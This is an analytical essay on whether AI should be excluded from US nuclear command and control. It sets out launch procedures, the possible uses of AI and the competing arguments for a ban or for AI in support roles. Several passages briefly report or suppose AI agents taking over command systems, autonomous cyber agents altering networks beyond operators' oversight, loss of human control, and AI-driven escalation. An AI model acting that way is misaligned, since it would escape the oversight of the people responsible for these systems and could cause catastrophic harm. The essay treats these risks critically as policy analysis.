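# Should AI be kept out of nuclear command and control? The argument from a possible intelligence explosion

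## How nuclear command works and where AI is entering it

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. It covers assessing threats, deciding whether to use the weapons, ordering their use and preventing unauthorised use. The United States is replacing much of its ageing command and control equipment, and officials and analysts disagree about whether artificial intelligence should have any part in command and control. Those who want to keep AI out altogether base much of their argument on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

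Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links and people that connect a head of state to the weapons. Most public knowledge concerns the American system. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, lists the five functions that the US government gave NC3 in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting war plans to events, convening the president and advisers, carrying the president's orders to the forces, and managing those forces. Depending on the function it serves, software can operate within a few seconds of a launch order or may never be closely involved in one.

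### From detection to launch

In a large missile attack on the United States, infrared satellites would probably detect the missiles first, from the heat of their rocket engines. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then pick up those on polar routes. Hays describes a requirement called "dual phenomenology", under which warning must come from several independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one cannot be mistaken for an attack.

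Officers assess the signals in a series of conferences over secure links, each with its own script. An early conference weighs the warning data, and a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger. The links connect the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations. In practice, some of them may not be on the call. Blair, a Princeton researcher, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that notification had often failed to reach key advisers in time, both in exercises and in real incidents. He wrote that sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. Blair also campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and he wrote the article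 to argue for reform.

The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the options and their consequences. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a single page showing the major options. The president may consult anyone or no one and needs nobody's consent. Contrary to common belief, the defence secretary does not confirm the order. Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon war room asks for a code from a card, the "biscuit", to confirm that the speaker is the president. It then sends the launch order, a short message that specifies the war plan and starting time and includes an unlock code and an authentication code. The crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe, and if the two match, they treat the order as genuine.

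Blair's figures for an attack in progress, with the briefing and the decision at their most compressed, are as follows.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Flight of a missile from the other side of the world | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a forward submarine | 15 minutes |
| Briefing of the president | as little as 30 seconds |
| President's deliberation and choice | 6 minutes or less |
| Authentication | a few seconds |
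| Preparing and sending the order | a couple of minutes |
| Launch checklist of the crews of silo-based missiles | a little over a minute |

The last five rows add up to roughly ten minutes. That leaves about 20 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight, or about five of a 15-minute flight, to detect the attack, assess it and get the president on the line. Proposals for AI in early warning are mainly meant to make better use of this remaining time. If software could clarify the warning sooner, more people would have longer to confer.

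The ten-minute limit applies only if the president intends to launch before the incoming missiles land, which is known as launch on warning. Blair pointed out that submarines at sea can wait months for direction. But he argued that the procedure still pushes presidents to launch at once, and he quoted Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". It is hard for outsiders to tell how far that is true today. Hays notes that the United States is deliberately vague about whether it would respond on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. The value of any minutes AI might save therefore depends on an undisclosed policy.

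### Always and never

The nuclear command system is designed to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call these two requirements positive and negative control, or the "always/never rule".

To meet the "always" requirement, the United States has several ways to send every order. Aircraft can replace command centres destroyed in an attack, send launch commands to silo-based missiles, and reach submerged submarines by very low frequency radio through long trailing antennas. Other safeguards serve the "never" requirement. Two people must act independently at critical points, no single person holds all the information needed for a launch, and electronic locks keep most weapons from arming without the right code.

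These demands conflict. A lock that stops an impostor can also stop a valid order, and each backup route for valid orders can also carry a false one. Hays observes that the locks' designers deliberately slowed the process to leave time for a last human check. Software tuned for speed tends to remove such delays.

NC3 equipment must also be formally certified to perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The certification procedure developed around closed systems that engineers could test from end to end. Hays reports that the military is already fielding dispersed satellite networks before anyone has worked out how to certify them, and that these networks may feed NC3 without being certified for it. He asks how the same standard could apply to machine learning that merges sensor data or advises on decisions, and he has no ready answer.

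### What counts as AI here

The oldest kind is rule-based automation, in which programmers specify how the machine responds to each input. NC3 has relied on it from the start. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to turn radar returns into aircraft tracks, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically picking out missile plumes from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early warning as semi-automated. A ban that covered rule-based automation would shut down early warning.

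A narrow classifier learns from labelled examples, instead of following hand-written rules, to sort inputs into categories such as missile plumes and reflections of the sun. Engineers can measure how often it errs if the test data resemble the data it will process in use. Nobody has recordings of a full-scale nuclear attack, so engineers must rely on simulations to measure its errors in the case that matters most.

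Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and can answer almost any question in words. Their outputs are so varied that no single error rate describes them. An agent is usually a language model with access to software tools. It can search files, run code and change settings over many steps without a person approving each one.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for instance to merge data from different command centres for early warning. It is probably also exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering language models. These claims come from an unclassified workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists in February 2025, so they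 are informed opinion rather than an inventory of systems in use. Some participants worried about AI agents taking over the command system and discussed physically isolating it from other networks.

### The functions, and how near each stands to a launch

Early warning attracts the most interest. A classifier would combine infrared and radar signals to estimate whether they come from missiles or from something harmless, such as space debris. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that tell trajectories apart in cluttered conditions. People would still stand between the software and the president, but its output would feed directly into the attack assessment, on which every later step depends. Experts seem to disagree about the danger, mostly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The workshop participants counted early warning among the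 low-stakes uses, but they were thinking of rule-based software that combines data streams, and they rated the risk higher when the talk turned to generative models. Hays puts threat assessment by opaque models in his highest class of risk when it drives a decision to launch on warning.

Intelligence fusion happens earlier, often before any launch. The software combines satellite images, intercepts and reports to find and track an adversary's missile forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical magazine report from June 2026, connects this to "left of launch", the Pentagon's phrase for stopping missiles while they are still on the ground. One firm in the field, Rhombus, has a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which some 25,000 proved accurate. That ratio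 is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about and how many of the errors were false alarms. Although this work is formally far from the launch decision, in a crisis a confident forecast that an enemy is about to fire could persuade a president to strike first, before the sequence in the table has begun.

Nuclear planning is closer still to the president's decision, because it produces the options the president chooses from. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, who wanted AI to help the command give the president options in a couple of minutes, when it might now ask for a couple of hours. Hays describes more ambitious tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions almost in real time and point out options that advisers had missed. These tools are forms of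 decision support, which is software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a person who decides. The workshop participants placed planning and decision support among the riskier uses. Good planning software would need a lot of data on the adversary's capabilities and on likely threats, and they worried that theory or biased information would fill the gaps in that data.

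Communications routing happens after the president has made a decision. Major General Ty Neuman of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, whom Trevithick also quotes, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces, because no operator could tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised. The software would transmit an order but would not affect its content. Hays still rates this use as a moderate risk, because automatic rerouting could cut a key official out of the conversation and unintentionally shift authority to someone else.

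AI used for cyber defence could affect nuclear command even though it has no role in choosing a target or judging an attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous agents that detect intrusions and repair networks faster than people can. To defend nuclear command, such an agent would need permission to alter the networks that carry attack warnings and launch orders, and it would alter them faster than any operator could follow.

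Maintenance is the least controversial use of AI. Software would use records of past faults to predict which antenna or relay will fail next, and a technician could check the prediction without time pressure. Hays rates the risk low, as did the workshop participants.

The uses of AI in force direction span the full range of risk. Monitoring the condition of missiles, submarines and bombers is routine, and Cotton said AI could plainly help with it. After a first strike, similar software might estimate which forces had survived and propose how to use them. Hays classes AI help with targeting and force allocation as a medium risk. He places software that carries out a strike without human authorisation at the highest level of risk, and the American generals in Trevithick's account rule it out.

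### How far adoption has gone

In October 2024 Cotton said that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools under human direction. In a statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, he wrote that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised a human in the loop, meaning that a weapon is used only if a person takes a positive step to use it. Much of this was a statement of intent, and he listed what STRATCOM lacked, including data scientists with expertise in AI and suitable computing platforms.

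Later evidence points the same way. Participants in the 2025 workshop judged that much of the American system was too old to run current AI, and they knew of no government guidance for deciding which uses to allow. In January 2026, Hays found STRATCOM exploring what AI could do, but he found no explicit policy decision to put it at the critical decision points. That June, the analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and office work, though they named cybersecurity for NC3 as an area where work continues. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that at a symposium in August 2026 Correll, Cotton's successor, listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current tasks, but did not say that the AI would go into NC3.

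The modernisation programme may matter more than any of these statements. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating, sustaining and modernising US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, though this covers far more than command systems (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The programme is due to replace the present communications satellites by the 2030s, and the designers of the new ones are leaving room for machine learning. Such choices last for decades. Hays thinks the systems now entering service will probably still be running when superintelligence exists, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and he considers present NC3 wholly unprepared for it.

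AI could also enter nuclear command indirectly, through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise the plan's three pillars as sense, make sense and act. AI would mainly support the second, by organising and analysing incoming information for commanders. The fourth of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An extended version, CJADC2, includes allies.

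Hays stresses that the network's main purpose is conventional war. But the separation between conventional and nuclear systems is already weak, because the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders spend most of their time on conventional traffic. If the two systems share data as well as satellites, an AI tool that the Pentagon approved for conventional targeting could shape what nuclear commanders see, without anyone deciding to put AI into NC3. Participants at the 2025 workshop raised this possibility and noted that it could happen without any intent on the software's part. It is some way off, as the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending in 2025 that the Pentagon draw up a framework to guide spending on CJADC2 and measure its progress.

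### Russia and China

There is much less evidence about the other large nuclear powers. Hays writes that the United States must anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese NC3, but this is a planning assumption, not a report of a working system. Two academic specialists on China spoke at the 2025 workshop, and the discussion was mainly about whether anything China did should change America's own analysis. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but that pledge does not show what software its warning centres use.

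Russia has a longer record with automation because it inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. Their discussion addresses Russia's motive but doesn't establish whether it has added any modern AI to the system. This lack of information is itself a risk. The Federation of American Scientists reported from its workshop that a government that cannot find out how a rival's command system works may assume the worst, including that the rival has connected its early warning to an automatic launch.

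## The case for keeping AI out entirely

Exclusion is the position that AI should have no part in nuclear command and control, not even in support roles such as early warning and planning. Its advocates seldom set out their reasoning in full, so the argument below is pieced together from what they and their allies have written.

1. AI is becoming more capable quickly, and the pace may increase once AI does much of the work of AI research.
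2. People's ability to understand and control AI is improving more slowly.
3. Nobody can undo a nuclear error.
4. AI in a support role shapes a decision even when a person makes it.
5. Therefore, states should keep nuclear weapons out of AI-enabled systems.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, but it applies to every part of nuclear command, including the people. The fourth premise separates the case for exclusion from the more popular demand for a human in the loop. If it were false, a rule that only a person may order a launch would be enough. The first two premises mainly affect how long a ban should last.

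### Support for the premises

The most striking support for the first premise comes from AI developers. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July 2026. They wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research" and warned of the risk that "capability development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting ...". Developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate how powerful their products will become, though here they were asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already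 visible in the role that coding agents play at AI companies. Some people describe the pace as a doubling every two years, which means little unless they specify what doubles.

In support of the second premise, advocates argue that little is known about how trained models work internally. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a neural network finds patterns in data in a way that is hard to follow, and that its results, unlike those of rule-based software, may not be repeatable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), a brief for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI, says that methods for explaining AI behaviour "lag far behind the state-of-the-art systems themselves". At the press conference for the Rome Declaration, discussed below, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz said that AI was "developing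 faster than humans can comprehend".

Most of this shows that our understanding of AI lags behind its capabilities. The premise requires that capabilities are also growing faster than understanding, and nobody in this debate offers a measurement of how fast understanding is growing. The opacity of current systems is still a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gap will be wider in ten years.

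The third premise rests on the scale of the harm. Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, wrote that even a regional nuclear war would kill hundreds of thousands of people directly and threaten billions with starvation through its effect on the climate. The harm would also be irreversible, so developers could not release the software, watch it fail and fix it, as they do with most software, if a failure might start a nuclear war.

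The argument for the fourth premise starts from how little time a president would have. Blair put the time for the choice itself at six minutes or less. By then, software might have filtered the warning signals, attached a confidence level to the assessment and ranked the options. The president would still make the decision, but would have no time to work out what the software had left out. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, imagines decision-makers choosing from a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. He calls having a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient".

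He and others also rely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. Chaudhry and Klein thought it unlikely that officers would contradict an AI system that reported a launch, whether or not it was right. Parke cited the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that people are very poor at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) calls it dangerously misleading to say that AI only offers "decision support". His main example is Israel's war in Gaza, and he argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. The comparison is imperfect for a president, who would face one decision, but it fits the officers in a warning centre better. Getto asks what Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved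 a false alarm in 1983, would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

Parke also claims that leaders would have less time to decide even if AI were used only in sensors and targeting. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to give leaders more time. Both could be right, because software might save one country two minutes while the same software in a rival's forces takes away five. Chaudhry and Klein describe an extreme case they call artificial escalation, in which each side's AI responds to moves by the other side's AI, and leaders defer to their own systems because they assume the enemy is doing the same.

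### What an intelligence explosion adds

An opaque classifier in a warning centre would be a problem even if AI stopped improving. But if opacity were the only problem, a pause would be enough. Alice Saltini, a specialist on AI and nuclear policy, proposed one in 2023, asking all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems until the models were far more explainable and reliable, or until there were robust criteria for using them. She based the proposal on the American moratorium on nuclear testing of 1992, which gave the government time to develop alternatives to testing and later helped it to support a test-ban treaty.

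She illustrated the danger with a story set during a war over Taiwan in 2029. A deep-learning system, trained on synthetic data, has detected every test launch correctly for four years. It then reports a salvo of submarine missiles that doesn't exist. The operator has no time for a second check and trusts the system because of its perfect record, and the United States launches a counterattack. The record is accurate but includes no conditions like those on the day of the false alarm, which some people later attribute to a routine submarine drill combined with odd weather.

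A moratorium on AI in nuclear command and control "until we understand it" assumes that understanding will catch up with capability. In an intelligence explosion, capability could keep growing faster than understanding, and the temporary ban would then become permanent.

An intelligence explosion would also make safety certifications go out of date sooner. Engineers certify a particular system, and if its successor works differently, they have to start again, because a favourable result for the old system is little evidence that the new one is safe. Nikita Gryazin proposes in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that states repeat their reviews of nuclear safeguards as the technology changes. This would work at a moderate pace of change. But if a review took a year and the software changed four times in that year, the reviewers would always be reporting on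 a system no longer in use.

One objection to excluding AI entirely is that a government could test one model, install it and never update it. A frozen classifier doesn't become more dangerous because a laboratory elsewhere has built a more capable system. To answer this, supporters of exclusion have to argue that competition would push governments to update the model. A military that believed its rival had a faster or more accurate system would want to upgrade, especially when AI was improving fastest and evaluators were furthest behind.

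By then it might also be difficult to remove AI altogether. Staff who once read the raw signals would have retired or moved to other work. New sensors might produce more data than people could read unaided. An exception that looked small when a government granted it could therefore stay in place after the evidence for it no longer applied.

The people who worry most about self-improving AI mostly don't demand a total ban, so an argument from an intelligence explosion to a ban has to take its first premise from one group and its conclusion from another. In a later editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote that recursive, self-improving AI systems would probably arrive soon and would increase the risk of catastrophe. Yet he asked for human control, independent audits and automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.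 Getto, who does demand a ban, argues from automation bias, opacity and the tendency of language models to escalate conflicts, and doesn't mention self-improvement.

### Three versions of the conclusion

"Keep AI out" can mean at least three things. The narrowest version is that AI should neither decide on a launch nor carry one out on its own. Most governments that have addressed the subject already say something close to this. Kimball quotes the American report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and a Russian report that describes human judgement as decisive. The case for this version requires little more than the third premise and some doubt about the machines' reliability, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

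A broader version, full exclusion, would also keep AI out of warning and advice. It depends on the fourth premise. Its clearest institutional advocate is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* says that the nine nuclear-armed states "must not integrate AI into nuclear weapons command and control systems". It cites past false alarms that people overruled and the risk that faster warfare will leave leaders less time. It mentions "self-taught machines" but makes no argument based on AI that improves itself.

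The broadest version would cut every link between nuclear forces and AI-enabled military networks. According to Kimball, if conventional and nuclear command share systems, a cyberattack on the conventional side can look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and a badly configured program meant for conventional operations could contribute to an accidental nuclear launch. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that software which merges many sources into one picture of the battlefield "may create false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions. Shanahan himself sets the limit at launch, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that authorising and executing a launch should remain the sole domain of human leaders.

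IPPNW (2024) comes nearest to the broadest version. In a submission on autonomous weapons, it called for work to begin on "a permanent firewall between AI and nuclear weapons", but in the same passage it supported efforts to regulate AI in nuclear command, which would be unnecessary if the firewall were complete. It did not say whether the firewall would cover satellites and data that nuclear forces share with conventional ones. If the firewall did cover them, the United States would have to buy separate equipment for much of what it now shares, and abandon the part of its JADC2 plan that integrates NC3.

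The table sets out what each of these advocates asks for and what would remain permissible.

| Advocate | Demand | AI still allowed in nuclear command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPPNW | No AI in command and control, a permanent firewall, and eventually abolition of the weapons | None |
| Getto | No AI in nuclear command, and legal safeguards for its use elsewhere in the armed forces | None |
| Parke | No AI in nuclear weapons, with abolition as the only adequate remedy | None |
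| Saltini, in 2023 | No neural networks in critical systems until they are explainable and reliable | Rule-based software, and neural networks in less critical systems |
| Chaudhry and Klein | A ban or extremely strict limits on the highest-risk uses, with human control at each step | Lower-risk uses |
| Kimball | Human control of any nuclear use, and no AI in choosing targets | Early warning, if it has no physical connection to launch authority |

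Getto is a recent graduate writing in a guest series for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and his views are his own. Saltini has since written, in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), that careful integration could have some benefits, including in intelligence collection and situational awareness. Neither she nor Kimball should be counted as a supporter of total exclusion.

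### The Rome Declaration

The largest recent gathering on the subject was held on 14 to 16 July 2026, first at the papal summer residence in Castel Gandolfo and then at Rome's city hall. Clarke counts more than 200 participants, including religious leaders, nuclear experts, AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics. According to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), 30 laureates and laureate organisations took part. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin report in *AI for peace* (2026) that over a dozen laureates signed the final text, the Rome Declaration.

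The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so as to maintain "meaningful human control". This falls short of full exclusion, because a treaty against reckless integration would permit careful integration. The text gives no test for telling the two apart, so a general who wanted AI in early warning could endorse it in good conscience.

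Its other nuclear demands would reduce the danger whether or not AI was involved. The participants want governments to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, move away from launch on warning, and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons. They also want "fail-safe reviews" of how easily someone could use AI to seize or manipulate nuclear forces. Gryazin's proposed minimum for human control, which presupposes AI in the system, is that decision-makers know when an assessment comes from AI, can challenge its assumptions, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

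The declaration addresses an intelligence explosion under a separate heading on the development of AI. It says that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it, and that no government should allow this. The participants would therefore deal with runaway improvement in the laboratories where it might begin, and they do not cite its prospect as a reason to isolate nuclear weapons.

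According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), IPPNW helped to initiate the assembly. It went there to press for abolition and for its permanent firewall, but the final text calls only for abolition and does not include the firewall. A similar assembly in Chicago the year before had also settled on human control, in that case over any AI-linked chain of decisions on nuclear use, UChicago News reported. Neither text is evidence that Nobel laureates as a group want AI out of nuclear command, although some signatories may well want that.

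### Rendall and colleagues on automated launch decisions

The Rome participants ruled out automated launch decisions but said little about why a government might want them. Rendall and two colleagues offer an explanation while arguing against an American race with China to build AI that surpasses people. They argue that a race would speed up military AI, which would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that a government short of time might hand the launch decision to a machine. Several states have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, as a precedent, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind.

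They also concede, as campaigners for exclusion rarely do, that delegation to AI "could lead to more rational decision-making". Elsewhere they note that highly capable AI might be less affected by the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement, and so might reduce the risk of war through misperception.

Those who want to keep AI out entirely argue that its abilities develop unevenly, so a system that excels in some respects might miss things that people grasp by intuition. They cite Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, who argued that AI programmed to assume a rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. AI systems also absorb the biases of their designers and training data, and adversaries can manipulate them with carefully chosen inputs. Leaders who overlooked these weaknesses might rely on AI too heavily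 in a crisis, even if they kept the final decision.

These are good reasons not to delegate to present systems or to moderately better ones. They are weaker against superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues limit the point about intuition to AI that falls short of it. If AI came to judge a crisis better than any president, incompetence would no longer be a reason to exclude it. The remaining objection would be that nobody could be sure what the system was trying to achieve, which is part of another danger the paper discusses, that people lose control of AI altogether. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion and wants AI kept out entirely therefore needs an argument beyond machine error. Rendall and colleagues mainly recommend that the United States work on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

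### Strict limits or a total ban

One can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, regards some of the risks of machine learning as inherent in the technology, but he also sees benefits in areas such as predictive maintenance and operational planning. He proposes principles for using AI responsibly, including meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. Software that predicts when an antenna will fail has almost no influence on a president's choice, so the fourth premise gives no reason to ban it.

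The third premise, that nuclear war is irreversible, can also count against excluding AI. If tired officers believed a false alarm that a classifier would have exposed, leaving the classifier out would be the irreversible mistake. Whether such classifiers exist is an empirical question that the premise doesn't settle.

The fourth premise has no natural limit, because AI can influence a president from outside the command system. Presidents read intelligence reports and follow the news, and AI increasingly shapes both. Chaudhry and Klein worry about fake videos that appear to show preparations for a nuclear attack, which could reach a leader however well engineers had isolated the command system. Even the broadest version of exclusion therefore fails if any influence from AI is unacceptable. But if the objection is only to strong influence, limits on AI can address it without excluding AI entirely.

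The case for a total ban also depends on the premise that limits short of a ban will not hold. Some evidence supports this. In March 2025 the head of STRATCOM was still writing about what AI would do for the command. A year later his successor, whom Kimball quotes, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball also notes that the State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI would have required human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and that the published version omits this requirement. Getto reports that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards that kept its Claude models out of fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and ordered Claude removed from all military systems.

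This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The STRATCOM statement is about data analysis and may not refer to NC3, and the dispute with Anthropic was not about nuclear weapons. Getto says that the Trump administration rolled back the 2024 agreement with China on human control, but the same administration repeated the American pledge in 2026. The pledge about launch has survived, at least on paper. AI has spread mainly in support roles, where no agreement limited it.

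An exclusionist could answer that a limit at the point of launch leaves everything before that point open, so AI could take over one task after another until the person at the end had little left to judge. Governments can also stretch a phrase like "meaningful human control" to fit whatever they have already installed, whereas under a total ban a single trained model in a warning centre would be a plain violation. That is an advantage only if other states could find out that the model was there. The rivalry that weakens limits would also weaken a ban, and a government that expected its rivals to cheat undetected would have little reason to keep to either.

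## The case for AI in support roles, with people deciding on launch

Many specialists who oppose a total ban also oppose letting AI launch weapons. They would use AI in warning, planning, communications and maintenance, and leave people to authorise and carry out any use of nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He said that AI had to be present throughout the system, while the decision to use the weapons stayed with the president.

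McGuire expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning, but he would leave the launch decision to the president. Keeping the president in charge takes a few very stressful minutes, and he thinks that removing the president would add a great deal of risk for little benefit. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, gave another reason for leaving the decision to people. He doubts that analysis alone could settle it, because it is political and depends on such things as whether the enemy's people would fight on.

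### How the software would help

The main benefit AI could offer in support roles is more time to respond to a warning. At present, analysts at NORAD, the warning command in Colorado, check a satellite alert against radar data before they confirm it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how software could speed this up. Hruby had run Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the two wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. Software could compare a missile's heat signature with those of earlier launches from the same site, and combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence. If satellites had already spotted launch preparations, it could start estimating the target before any radar detected the missile. The president could then begin conferring before analysts had confirmed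 the alert.

Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders would have about 15 minutes to decide during an attack by intercontinental missiles, so saving even two minutes would help. But part of the saving comes from alerting leaders on weaker evidence. If the radars then detected no missiles, someone would have to call off a discussion of nuclear retaliation that had already begun.

Hypersonic missiles make this trade-off harder, because they manoeuvre in flight and ground radars detect them late. Software trained on how each type of missile can fly might narrow down the possible targets. Its estimate would improve the longer it tracked the missile, but the extra tracking would leave the president less time to decide.

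Software can also learn how a network or sensor normally behaves and flag departures, which might be signs of an intruder in a communications network or a failing radar component that is about to produce false tracks. Hruby and Miller think AI that reroutes messages could also calm a crisis, because a government that expected its communications links to recover would have less reason to escalate when it lost some of them. But the defensive software also gives attackers something new to corrupt.

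Better planning tools could offer a president options short of escalation. Hruby and Miller imagine a system that simulates a conflict many times by playing against itself, to estimate which moves lead towards a nuclear exchange. They want governments to declare that any such tool will always propose non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones. Vaddi gave an example of how AI might reduce the need for nuclear weapons. The United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to destroy a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest, because its information about the launcher's position could be out of date. With faster tracking, a conventional weapon already circling nearby might be enough.

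Mobile launchers and submarines protect a country's second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helped an enemy find them, their owner would have a stronger reason to fire early.

Nobody has shown that AI would give leaders more time in practice, and extra time would help only if they used it to think. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop said that governments could also create time in other ways, some perhaps less risky, and that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one panellist at its February 2026 roundtable defended delay itself, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and leaves room for restraint.

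### Lin's principles

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, wants policymakers to judge each use of AI separately. He sets out five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which are summarized below.

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
2. Nobody can judge the risks of AI in isolation from a country's nuclear forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
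3. States are very unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing its uses carefully.
5. In the right setting, AI can strengthen human control over the weapons.

Lin thinks a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't go far enough. He imagines a chain of software that takes in satellite data and gives the president a confident recommendation, with no person in between. This would satisfy the promise because the president would still decide, but the president would have no other information to base the decision on.

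Lin's point about forces and doctrine adds to the possible remedies. A false warning is most dangerous to a country that might launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit. If the country scrapped those missiles, it would have less need to launch on warning, and errors in its warning software would matter less. He takes no position on scrapping them.

He suggests software that helps screen people with nuclear duties as an example of AI that strengthens control. The Pentagon already evaluates them continuously for signs of trouble such as debt, drug use or security violations. AI could pick out items for a person to review and help identify people at the door, for instance by the way they walk.

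Since Lin expects no treaty, much depends on how well states choose their own uses of AI. He offers six criteria for telling safer uses from riskier ones. The table applies them to software that predicts when a missile part will fail and to a language model that writes the assessment of an apparent attack. Predictive maintenance is Lin's own example of a safer use. He doesn't grade the attack assessment, but it is clearly riskier by his criteria.

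| Criterion | Predictive maintenance | AI-written attack assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the stakes low? | Usually | No |
| Do businesses do something similar? | Yes, with aircraft and factory machines | No |
| Do people have time to review the output? | Days or weeks | Minutes at most |
| Can they check it against the facts? | Yes, by testing the part | Only in part before the missiles would land |
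| Can the work continue without the AI? | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Only if analysts still read the sensor data |
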